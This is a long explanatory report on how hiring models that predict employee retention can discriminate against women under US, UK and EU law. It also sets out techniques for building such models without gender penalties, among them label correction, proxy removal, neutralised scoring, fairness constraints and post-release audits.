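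Title VII's exception for bona fide occupational qualifications allows an employer to require a particular sex when doing so is reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. Hiring a woman to play a female role is a standard example. The Supreme Court read the exception narrowly in UAW v. Johnson Controls (1991), in which a battery maker had barred women who could have children from work that exposed them to lead. The Court held that the exception depends on whether women can do the job, and that the extra cost of employing them does not justify excluding them. A shorter expected stay is the same kind of cost, because a warehouse worker who may leave in nine months can still do the job today.

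The EU and Britain have similar exceptions for genuine occupational requirements. A women's refuge might use one when it recruits a counsellor, but an employer that only wants lower turnover would find it very hard to do so.

### Predicting that a woman will leave

The British case Horsey v Dyfed County Council (1982) concerned a prediction about employee retention. Mrs Horsey was a trainee social worker in Aberystwyth, and the council agreed to send her on a two-year course in Maidstone, in south-east England. Her husband then took a job in London so that they could live together. The council withdrew its permission and funding because it thought she would probably not come back.

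The Employment Appeal Tribunal found that the council had relied on a general assumption that married women follow their husbands' jobs. It held that acting on such an assumption was discrimination, even if sex was not the only reason for the decision. The assumption was especially unsuited to Mrs Horsey, because her husband had followed her.

British law does not accept a retention gap between men and women as a defence to direct sex discrimination, even if the employer's records show that the gap is real. The Equality Act 2010 has no general defence of justification for such discrimination. In a 2004 race case, the House of Lords held that immigration officers at Prague airport had directly discriminated against Roma travellers by questioning them more closely because they were more likely to seek asylum in Britain. Baroness Hale explained that people must be treated as individuals, whether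 or not most members of their group have the trait in question.

European judges have been equally strict about pregnancy. In 1981, Elisabeth Dekker applied to teach at a Dutch training centre for young adults and told the selection committee that she was three months pregnant. The committee thought she was the best candidate, but the centre rejected her because its insurer would not cover her sick pay during maternity leave and it couldn't afford to pay both her and a replacement.

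The European Court of Justice ruled in 1990 that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, even if every other candidate is a woman, and that the employer's financial loss does not justify it. In Tele Danmark (2001), the Court ruled in favor of a woman whose pregnancy would keep her away for much of a six-month contract. An employer in the EU therefore can't justify penalizing a woman for pregnancy, even when the job is short and she is certain to be absent.

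American law has treated pregnancy discrimination as sex discrimination since 1978. Software can bring pregnancy into a hiring decision even when an applicant hasn't disclosed it. *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (Kim, 2017) describes companies mining personal data to predict whether an employee is pregnant or trying to conceive. A retention model that used such a prediction would be very hard to defend as gender-blind.

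### Challenging a career-break penalty

An employer that chooses a proxy to exclude women discriminates directly. More often, nobody intends to penalize women, and a rejected woman has to bring a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court first allowed these claims in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), where a power company required workers to have a high-school diploma and pass an intelligence test. These requirements excluded many Black workers and were not significantly related to job performance. Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII in 1991.

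A claim now has three steps, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a legal opinion from the US Justice Department:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

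The earlier employer's model penalised career breaks, and for that reason alone it rejected 30 percent of women and 10 percent of men. A rejected woman would first identify the practice she is challenging, either the penalty itself or the whole score. Title VII lets a court treat a selection process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. This could help her if the model is a random forest, which has no single weight on career breaks.

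The employer would then have to show that staying matters in this job and that the score predicts who will stay. Whether it can show the second depends on how it labelled its past employees. If the records counted maternity leave as leaving, the score partly predicts who will take leave and come back. The employer might then have good evidence that the score predicts that label but no evidence that it predicts who will quit.

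At the third step, the applicant could propose removing the break from the model, because within each gender it did not predict who would stay. But the employer could reply that removing it would lead to about four extra departures per 1,000 hires, since 57.4 percent of people without a break stayed, compared with 57.0 percent of everyone.

A court should not count that gain. The penalty for a career break works only because women are more likely to have taken one, and the employer could not lawfully have used sex itself to get the same four employees. If courts did count the gain, a pure proxy would be easier to defend the more accurately it revealed an applicant's sex.

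The woman might also propose something more useful to the employer, such as asking all applicants what hours they want. The National Women's Law Center (2026), an American advocacy group, describes the third step as a search for a different policy that would meet the employer's needs without the same unjustified harm. She would need evidence that the new question predicted retention about as well, but the employer has most of the data.

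### The four-fifths rule

The impact ratio in this example is 0.78, just below the American warning level of 0.80, or four-fifths. California used the same figure in its 1972 guidelines, and four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies generally treated a ratio below four-fifths as evidence that a test had adverse impact. If a test had no adverse impact, the employer did not have to prove that the test was valid.

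Raghavan and Kim point out that the four-fifths rule was never the legal definition of discrimination, though many software developers treat it as one. The agencies called it a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look at, and the Supreme Court has said it is no more than that for judges. An applicant can win a case with a ratio above 0.80 and lose with one below it.

The four-fifths rule can be unreliable when there are few applicants. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, a ratio of 0.67. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. If the firm with fewer applicants had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have shown adverse impact against men instead of women.

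Courts therefore usually ask how likely the difference is to arise by chance. Even at Raghavan and Kim's larger firm, a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in ten, too often to meet the usual 5 percent standard. With many applicants, a gap can meet that standard even when the ratio is above the warning level. When the employer in the earlier example ranked 10,000 people on the signal alone, it hired 461 women and 539 men, a ratio of about 0.85. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. The employer might have to justify this ranking even though it hired more women than it would have with perfect knowledge.

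The ratio is also a poor measure of differences in rejection rates. An employer that rejects 1 percent of men and 20 percent of women has an impact ratio of 0.81, although women are 20 times as likely to be rejected.

Raghavan and Kim see a further danger when developers adjust a model until it meets a target ratio, because an employer can improve the ratio without treating anyone better. Suppose 90 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women pass the career-break screen. If ten more men with career breaks apply and fail, the men's pass rate drops to 82 percent and the ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.86, even though no more women have passed. Developers have little excuse for relying on this ratio, because they can run more informative checks before using a model than a court can afterwards.

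### Whether accuracy is a defence

In their 2015 evidence to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, Barocas and Selbst separated models that discriminate because they are "not good enough" from models that discriminate because they are "too good". A model trained on faulty labels is not good enough, and an employer would struggle to validate it. They were more worried about the second kind, accurate models that use proxies. If such a model predicts a trait the employer may legitimately look for, it may well pass as valid, however many women it excludes.

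Courts disagree about how strong the evidence for a test must be, but the test doesn't have to be perfect. Retention is unusually easy to defend as a goal because the Uniform Guidelines let an employer use length of service as a measure of success without a full job analysis, provided it can show that length of service matters in its workplace. A call centre with high training costs could probably show this.

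The Office of Legal Counsel would make the defence easier still. In its view, a practice only has to be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that selection procedures are job-related. Almost any retention score that predicted better than chance would meet that standard. An applicant would then have to prove that her alternative practice worked equally well and cost no more. The employer would win if that was reasonably debatable.

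In reply to Barocas and Selbst's worry, Kim argues that it is circular to ask whether a model is "job related" if that only means correlated with the outcome, because software builds these models by searching for such correlations. She thinks the important question is what the correlation means, particularly whether it is causal and so a reliable guide to future behaviour. She argues that Title VII, read closely, directly bars employers from sorting workers in ways that worsen inequality between protected groups, a harm she calls classification bias.

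Kim's question works well for the career break in the example, which predicted leaving but did not cause it. It is less helpful when the real cause is unjust. At the southern depot, women left because a supervisor harassed them, so a model that predicted their departures would have found a causal pattern that was stable for as long as he stayed. Her question may also be too strict for harmless features, because few employers could prove that an answer to a personality question causes anyone to stay. Courts could get much of the benefit by requiring employers to show, using the earlier tests for proxies, that a feature still predicts retention once sex is known.

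### Proportionality in the EU and UK

European law has a similar claim, indirect discrimination, but requires more of the employer. Once a woman shows that a neutral practice puts women at a particular disadvantage, the employer must show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires the practice to be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

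The difference between American and British law matters most for weak predictors. The employer in the earlier example might save $18 per hire by counting how often applicants had moved home, but would hire fewer women. In an American court, the employer could argue against dropping this feature because doing so would cost $18 more per hire. A British tribunal can weigh that saving against the harm to women and decide that it is too small. The British employer must also address whether a less harmful method exists, while in the United States the applicant must prove that one does.

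An employer in Britain or the EU also cannot justify using the score only by saying that it saves money. It would have a stronger case if it argued that patients need familiar nurses or that new recruits take a year to train, and then showed that the score helps.

An applicant doesn't have to explain why the model disadvantages women. In Essop v Home Office (2017), older and ethnic-minority staff passed a promotion test less often than others, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference. The same reasoning should apply to a random forest that gives women lower scores for no obvious reason.

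Figures that could show discrimination are harder to get. The EU Court held in Danfoss (1989) that when a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that it doesn't discriminate. But in Meister (2012) it held that a rejected applicant for a software developer job had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, although judges could take the company's silence into account.

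### American enforcement in December 2026

In Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the EEOC stopped investigating such claims. The agency's 2026 enforcement plan prioritizes intentional discrimination. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced the plan and pointed to the growing use of AI tools that can contain hidden biases.

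The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June 2026, and the Justice Department presented it as part of carrying out the order. The Office argues that disparate-impact claims push employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. To prevent this, the Office would limit liability to practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination.

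The concern is reasonable because an employer that worries only about its impact ratio may be tempted to adjust scores by group. But the proposed solution fits poorly with Griggs, in which the Supreme Court said that good intentions did not excuse a harmful test. Most of the opinion is about race, and American courts examine government distinctions by race more strictly than those by sex, so the constitutional argument is probably weaker against a claim brought by women.

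An opinion from the Justice Department can't repeal a statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still be liable for disparate impact, but that they should expect defendants to use the Office's arguments in court.

The Uniform Guidelines are disappearing in stages:

- In July 2026, OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, announced that it was removing references to them from its own hiring regulations.
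- The Labor Department rescinded its rules for federal contractors, including its copy of the guidelines, from 26 October, as Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* reports.
- The EEOC announced in July that it planned to rescind most of its own copy.

The EEOC has its own copy of the guidelines, which is the one that matters most to private employers. HR Daily Advisor overlooked that copy in describing the Labor Department's rules as the only regulations that included the guidelines.

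In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent the White House a plan to withdraw "decades-old guidelines" on hiring for review, a step that comes before a rule is final. Given the July announcement, these are almost certainly the Uniform Guidelines. The EEOC had projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but such dates often slip, so employers should check that the rule has been published before assuming the guidelines have been withdrawn.

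National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still use the three-step claim after withdrawal, because it is in Title VII itself. Employers would lose the accepted method of proving that a test is job-related, including the helpful passage on length of service. Courts might still use the method, because it reflects decades of research and earlier judgments.

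A separate EEOC proposal would end the duty to keep records showing how selection procedures affect each sex. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) notes that employers have relied partly on this duty as their legal basis for collecting data on applicants' gender. Without such data, an employer can't test its model for proxies for gender, and a woman who sues has less evidence. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* adds that some state laws may still require employers to collect the data.

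### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case about hiring software also involves gaps in work history. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software, claiming that its tools had screened him out of jobs at many other companies. Judge Rita Lin ruled in 2024 that Workday might be liable even though it was not the employer. Both a vendor of retention scores and its clients could therefore face claims.

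On 22 June 2026, Lin let most of the recent additions to the lawsuit proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that one concerns "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment. She also ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to people outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters.

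The plaintiffs in the case against Workday allege discrimination against women, although the case is best known for its claims about race, age and disability. The June ruling on employment gaps is about disability, so it doesn't decide whether a gap is an unlawful proxy for sex. The court also hasn't found that Workday's software penalises gaps. Workday denies the claims and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

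Few people have brought cases like this. One likely reason, according to Claims Journal, is that many applicants don't know when an employer has used AI to assess them.

### State and city rules

Some American states and cities have tightened their rules while the federal government has loosened its own. These four bear most directly on retention scores:

| Place | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
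| New York City | Enforced since July 2023 | A yearly independent bias audit, a published summary and notice to candidates |
| California | Since October 2025 | No discrimination through automated systems or proxies; employers keep records for four years |
| Illinois | Since January 2026 | No AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring; notice that the employer is using AI |
| Colorado | Passed in 2024, then postponed to 30 June 2026 | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, with notice and a chance to appeal |

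New York City requires the audit to report impact ratios by sex but sets no minimum ratio. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the shares of men and women who score above the median. This comparison can badly understate the effect of a strict cut-off. In the earlier example, the gender-aware score would have a ratio of 0.70 in such an audit, while hiring only the top tenth would give 0.45.

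California defines a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. A career break could qualify if its correlation with gender is strong enough. Whether an employer tried to test for bias can count as evidence in a California case. Illinois specifically bans using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, so an employer there that scores applicants by commuting distance should be careful about how it calculates that distance.

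Colorado's law is the broadest and the least settled. Legislators postponed it while they debated whether to narrow it, so employers need to check which version applies. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. The order can't repeal a state law, but a court could block one.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. A retention score used in screening would normally fall into this class. Its provider would have to manage risks, examine the training data for possible bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers would have to assign a competent person to oversee the system and tell applicants they were using it.

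The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Employers should confirm which date became law before planning around either. The bans on direct and indirect sex discrimination already apply to retention scores.

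## How to build a retention model that does not penalise gender

A builder chooses what the model predicts, then which features it uses, how it learns from them, and how its scores are used to decide whom to hire. Women can be disadvantaged at each stage, and fixing a problem at one stage rarely fixes a problem at another. Correcting the labels comes first because every later stage depends on them.

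### Correcting the target and the labels

An employer that wants workers who perform well and stay can train one model to predict performance and another to predict retention, then combine the scores. A trustworthy measure of performance is hard to find. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) compares the options. Past screening decisions are plentiful but measure quality only indirectly, and a model trained on hiring managers' ratings mostly learns to reproduce the managers' opinions. Records of actual job performance are better, but few employers have enough of them.

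The retention label should count only the exits the employer wants to predict. Survival analysis can include a laid-off employee's time up to the layoff without counting the layoff as a resignation.

Suppose an employer hires 100 men and 100 women, then closes a branch after six months and lays off 20 of the women before anyone resigns. By the end of the year, 40 of the men and 32 of the remaining women resign. A yes-or-no label shows 60 percent of men and 48 percent of women staying. Survival analysis gives 60 percent for both, because 48 of the 80 women who were not laid off stayed. This correction assumes that the laid-off women would otherwise have resigned at the same rate as the rest. It fails if managers laid off the people they expected to quit.

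The builder can measure retention by the date employment ended instead of the date of the last ordinary pay packet, so that someone on parental leave when the employer checks still counts as employed. This also protects fathers who take leave. A person who resigns at the end of leave counts as having left, but the employer should find out whether it refused them shorter hours.

Harassment is harder to deal with, because the employer may not know why someone resigned. If it does know, and has dismissed the harasser, it can treat those exits like the layoffs. If the harasser is still there, relabelling the records would only hide the problem.

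Corrected labels may make the model look less accurate if the builder still tests it against the old ones, but that apparent drop does not matter. The real drawback is that fewer exits remain to learn from, which makes the estimates noisier. The law is unlikely to prohibit the correction as long as the employer codes men's and women's exits by the same rules.

### Removing gender and its proxies

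Dropping the gender field has little effect on retention. In the earlier example with a retention gap of 0.2, it leads to about four extra early departures per 1,000 hires and raises the impact ratio from 0.45 to 0.85, provided that no other feature reveals gender. Discrimination law generally requires this step anyway.

The builder can then delete first names and the names of women's colleges, which have no plausible bearing on how long anyone stays. Deleting features that predict retention in their own right does more harm. If deleting work history and commuting distance lowered the signal's reliability (ρ) from 0.20 to 0.15 in the same example, about 36 more of every 1,000 hires would leave within the year, nine times the increase from dropping gender.

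In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) studied models that predict whether defendants will miss a court date, and concluded that excluding every input correlated with race might leave no inputs at all. Removing every input correlated with gender could cause a similar problem in hiring models, since work history, hours and choice of occupation all differ between men and women.

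Deleting useful features can widen the predicted gap between groups. The Stanford MS&E 125 chapter simulates 5,000 people in two groups whose true outcomes differ by 10.5 percentage points. A model given group membership, a relevant predictor and a proxy reproduced that gap, while a model given only the proxy predicted a gap of 14.7 points. The chapter uses this result to warn against simply dropping the protected attribute, but the second model also lacked the relevant predictor.

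Removing a proxy can increase discrimination when it works in combination with another. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) simulated a case in which the outcome depended mainly on whether two features matched, which they did for 75 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other. Each feature by itself was far more common in one group than in the other. Removing one of the features and retraining the model raised the paper's measure of discrimination from 14.0 to 24.8 percent. A builder should therefore rerun the tests for proxies after every deletion.

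### Training with gender and scoring without it

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a method that keeps a feature's own predictive value and removes the part that comes from standing in for a protected trait. The builder includes gender when training the model, so that career breaks and other features don't absorb its effect. The model then scores every applicant as if they had the same gender, or the same mixture of the two.

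Let μ(x, g) be the predicted chance of staying for someone with features x and gender g. A gender-blind model in effect calculates

Σ μ(x, g) × P(g | x)

where the sum runs over both genders and P(g | x) is the chance that someone with those features is a woman or a man. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, use this formula to show how a model can infer a trait it was never given. The neutralised score is

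Σ μ(x, g) × P*(g)

where P*(g) is a fixed mixture, such as half and half, that doesn't depend on the applicant's features. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) builds its prices from the same two ingredients, a prediction that includes the protected trait and a fixed distribution of that trait.

In the career-break example, 60 percent of men and 54 percent of women stayed, whether or not they had taken a break. Women were 75 percent of the people who had taken a break and 43.75 percent of those who had not.

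| Applicant | Gender-blind score | Neutralised score |
|---|---:|---:|
| With a break | 0.75 × 54 + 0.25 × 60 = 55.5% | 0.5 × 54 + 0.5 × 60 = 57.0% |
| Without a break | 0.4375 × 54 + 0.5625 × 60 = 57.4% | 0.5 × 54 + 0.5 × 60 = 57.0% |

The false penalty disappears, so everyone now passes a cut-off of 56 percent and the impact ratio rises from 0.78 to 1. The employer loses about four stayers per 1,000 hires. If a break did lower the chance of staying by 2 points, the neutralised model would deduct those 2 points, while the gender-blind model would deduct 3.9.

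Pope and Sydnor tested the method on data from an American system that profiles unemployed workers. They report that it can remove proxy effects while predicting better than a model that excludes the contentious variables.

Yang and Dobbie applied the same idea to race, using records of about 264,000 defendants in New York City. If judges released the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, Black defendants would be 63.6 percent of those released under a model that used race, 69.5 percent under one that left it out, and 70.4 percent under the neutralised model. Most of the improvement came from dropping race, although the last step would still have led to the release of about 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years of data. Retention models might show a similar pattern, with a large gain from removing gender and a smaller one from neutralising its proxies.

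Yang and Dobbie's other method trains the model only on white defendants and applies it to everyone. An employer could train only on men, which would also give a career break no weight in the example. But this would discard women's records, and a feature can predict retention differently for women than for men.

Neutralising has weaknesses too. No men attended women's colleges, so a model has no data on how long a male graduate of one would stay, and a flexible model such as a random forest may predict this badly. If a career break lowers women's chance of staying by 4 percentage points and doesn't affect men's, a half-and-half mixture takes 2 points off everybody with a break, including the men. Neutralising also can't correct false labels, and it leaves selection rates unequal when a relevant feature, such as being available at night, is more common among men.

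The legal position of this approach in the United States is promising but unsettled. The model gives the same score to two applicants who differ only in gender, and Yang and Dobbie argue that this respects equal protection better than a model that omits the trait. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that courts will probably treat many fairness techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action", which carries serious legal risk. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, however, argues that the law doesn't forbid all awareness of race, and that a correction faces special scrutiny only if it counts as disparate treatment or a racial classification.

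All three works are mainly about race, and private employers' use of gender falls under Title VII. Neutralising should still be easier to defend than adding points for women, because it gives no applicant credit for being a woman. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could require models that isolate the predictive power of permitted features. Either way, the employer needs records of its workers' gender.

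### Forcing equal rates

A builder can also require the model's decisions to satisfy a formula. Write Ŷ = 1 if the employer selects an applicant, Y = 1 if the applicant would stay, and A for gender. Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, means

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man)

Equal true-positive rates, or equality of opportunity, means that the employer selects the same share of the women and men who would stay:

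P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = man)

The next table applies these rules to the earlier example with a retention gap of 0.2, in which 50 percent of the women and 58 percent of the men would stay for a year. The last two rows use a separate cut-off for each gender.

| Rule | Women hired | Men hired | Female stayers hired | Male stayers hired | Hires who stay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
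| Gender-aware, one cut-off | 6.2% | 13.8% | 10% | 20% | 83.9% |
| Gender-blind, one cut-off | 9.2% | 10.8% | 15% | 16% | 83.5% |
| Equal true-positive rates | 9.6% | 10.4% | 15% | 15% | 83.4% |
| Equal selection rates | 10.0% | 10.0% | 16% | 15% | 83.2% |

Selecting men and women at equal rates leads to about seven more early departures per 1,000 hires than the gender-aware ranking, and only three more than the gender-blind one. The gender-blind model comes close to equal true-positive rates without any constraint, as long as it contains no proxies for gender.

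No row satisfies both rules, and the reason is arithmetic. For each gender,

true-positive rate = selection rate × share of hires who stay ÷ share of applicants who would stay

Under equal selection, about 80 percent of the women hired and 86 percent of the men would stay. The true-positive rates are therefore 10 × 80/50, or about 16 percent, for women and 10 × 86/58, or about 15 percent, for men. For these rates to match under equal selection, only 74 percent of the women hired could stay. If the scores are calibrated for both genders, the employer could reach 74 percent only by passing over some of the women most likely to stay. When men and women stay at different rates, calibrated scores can satisfy both equal selection and equal true-positive rates only by coincidence.

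Failing one of these tests doesn't prove that a model uses proxies. Lindholm and colleagues give an example where the protected trait has no bearing on insurance claims once the other features are known, and the obvious fair price uses only one of those features. That price still fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, which requires predictions to be equally reliable for each group. They also note that demographic parity would stop one insurer from using the feature but allow a rival to use it, only because their customers differ. Employers with different applicants would face the same inconsistency.

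Some builders try to select men and women at equal rates with a model that uses gender in training but not in scoring. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows how this can go wrong. It simulates an employer that had hired purely on work experience, of which men had more. The model's inputs also included hair length, which had never affected hiring. When required to hire men and women at nearly equal rates, the model favoured applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone wouldn't have got them the job.

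Lipton and colleagues found a similar effect with real applicants. They took about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science and changed the records of a quarter of the admitted women to rejections, to imitate past bias. They then trained a constrained gender-blind model. It rejected 43 people whom an ordinary model would have admitted, including five women whose other characteristics resembled men's. A constrained retention model could similarly reward men who had taken a career break and penalise women who hadn't.

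Neutralising and the constraint both use gender in training. Neutralising removes the weight a feature gained because it correlates with gender, while the constraint adds weight to whichever features identify women until the rates match.

Lipton and colleagues prove that separate cut-offs for each group give the most accurate decisions for any chosen pair of selection rates. Separate cut-offs also preserve the ranking within each group, so no woman loses her place to another woman with a lower score. On the admissions data, they made the two selection rates almost equal and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

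Separate cut-offs are open to the objection that they treat applicants differently because of gender, which is direct discrimination. They are especially risky in the United States, where a 1991 law bans adjusting employment-related test scores or cut-offs by sex. Lipton and colleagues argue that a blind model which can reconstruct gender from other features should be no less suspect. That is a good argument against the blind model, but it doesn't make separate cut-offs lawful. An employer that can lawfully use neither is better off with corrected labels and a neutralised model, though some difference in selection rates may remain.

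Estimates of how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer vary, partly because researchers define accuracy differently. Jaramillo, Squires and Togelius (2024), in *Understanding trade-offs in classifier bias with quality-diversity optimization*, sampled promotion records so that 65 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women had received promotions. Their most accurate model was right 68.8 percent of the time and selected women for promotion at 0.24 times the men's rate. The best model that met the four-fifths rule was right 64.8 percent of the time and selected women at 0.83 times the men's rate.

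Those four points are hard to interpret because the researchers deliberately biased the records and then measured accuracy as agreement with them. In a sample with equal promotion rates, meeting the rule lowered accuracy by only about one point. The researchers also cite a test of 17 ways of reducing bias, which improved fairness in about 46 percent of cases, worsened it in 25 percent, and significantly reduced accuracy in 66 percent. A builder therefore can't assume that a standard fairness tool has helped.

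### Hiring people the model is unsure about

The simplest way to find out how long rejected applicants would have stayed is to hire some of them by lottery. If the employer in the example filled 50 of its 1,000 places at random from all applicants, about 12 more hires would leave within the year. At $3,000 per early departure, this would cost $36 per hire, averaged over all 1,000. Drawing only from applicants just below the cut-off would cost almost nothing, but the employer would not learn about those far below it. Even with the full lottery, the employer would learn slowly, because a retention rate based on 50 people has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

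A more targeted approach is to raise the estimated retention rate when it is based on few records. In the earlier example of 1,000 employers with records of 20 women each, about 128 stopped hiring women because, by chance, fewer than half had stayed. If each employer instead added one standard error to its estimate, only about 21 would stop. An employer where nine of the 20 women stayed, for example, would raise its estimate from 45 percent to 56 percent, so it would keep hiring women and gathering data on whether they stay.

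The credit also makes employers slower to respond when a low estimate is right. If the women's true chance of staying were 40 percent instead of 60, about 584 of the 1,000 employers would keep hiring them for the time being, compared with 245 without the credit.

*Hiring as Exploration* (2020), by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, tested an algorithm that favoured candidates whose potential was more uncertain, using records of applicants for professional jobs at a large American company. The algorithm chose more Black and Hispanic applicants for interview than the company's recruiters did, and the people it chose were more likely to be hired. Conventional models also improved the hiring rate, but they selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The study measured who got hired, so it does not show whether this approach would select more people who stay.

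A lottery open to everyone raises few legal problems. Extra credit for women as a group would be direct discrimination, even if the employer's reason was that it had hired too few women to judge how long they stay. It would be safer to calculate the model's uncertainty about each candidate from job-related features, such as an unusual mix of experience, and leave gender out.

### Balanced shortlists

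Some employers leave the model unchanged and require equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist. Parasurama and Ipeirotis examined how much this would change who gets hired, using records of about 799,000 applicants to eight American technology companies. In jobs where women were a minority of applicants, they made up 31 percent of the pool on average. With a balanced shortlist, women were 50 percent of those shortlisted but only 41 percent of the simulated finalists.

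The women's share fell even though the calculation assumed that managers were unbiased. When fewer women than men apply, the employer has to set a lower cut-off for women to fill half the shortlist with them, so the shortlisted women have lower average scores than the men. If the manager judges candidates by much the same criteria as the algorithm, they will tend to lose at the interview. Balancing the shortlist changes nothing if the two sets of criteria are identical, whereas half the hires would be women if the criteria were unrelated.

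The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.43. It was higher in technical jobs, perhaps because a CV shows technical skills more clearly. The policy fell furthest short in engineering, where women made up the smallest share of applicants. They went from 23 percent of applicants to 36 percent of finalists there, compared with 38 to 47 percent in customer service.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose an algorithm that picks strong candidates while keeping the men and women on the shortlist as similar as possible on the manager's predicted scores. In their simulations, it led to the most women being hired, with little loss of quality. They had no records of job performance, so they invented the quality scores. They also assumed that managers wouldn't change their behaviour in response to the policy, although some managers might take a balanced shortlist as a sign that the women on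 it were weaker.

A balanced shortlist might work better with a retention score than with most other scores, because interviewers may learn little about how long someone will stay. Parasurama and Ipeirotis treat balanced shortlists as a permitted alternative to hiring quotas, but that may be too optimistic when the shortlist comes from a test, because a lower cut-off for women looks much like the separate cut-offs Congress banned in 1991. An American employer could instead interview more people or advertise more widely, neither of which requires different cut-offs.

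### Checks before and after release

Four checks cover most of the faults that a builder is likely to miss:

| Check | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | Apply the planned cut-off to past applicants | Repeat it for each job, with real selections |
| Error rates by sex | Compare the shares of would-be stayers rejected, using records kept out of training | Use people hired by lottery to estimate the errors among low scorers |
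| Stability | Train on older recruits and test on newer ones, job by job | Compare each new intake with the one before |
| Exit reasons | Check that the labels separate resignations from layoffs and leave | Look for causes that affect one sex more and that the employer could remove |

The impact ratio is the easiest measure to calculate, which may explain why vendors have relied on it. When Raghavan and colleagues reviewed 18 vendors' websites in April 2019, three vendors named the four-fifths rule, eight mentioned bias only in general terms and three didn't mention bias. Pymetrics was one of the three that named the rule. Its pooled results still didn't show the adverse impact by race in some positions, so employers should check the ratio for each job.

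Small numbers make the other checks less reliable. If 100 women each have a predicted 60 percent chance of staying, the share who stay could easily fall anywhere from 50 to 70 percent by chance alone. An employer with few women on its staff may need to combine several years of records, which makes it slower to notice a change between cohorts.

A model that passes every statistical check may still produce unfair results for applicants. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Arvind Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. According to Parasurama and Ipeirotis, for example, LinkedIn changed its recruiting tool to show recruiters a better balance of men and women, but its own analyses did not make clear whether this led to more messages or interview requests. An employer should therefore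 also track whether managers interview the women the model scores, hire them and give them reasons to stay.
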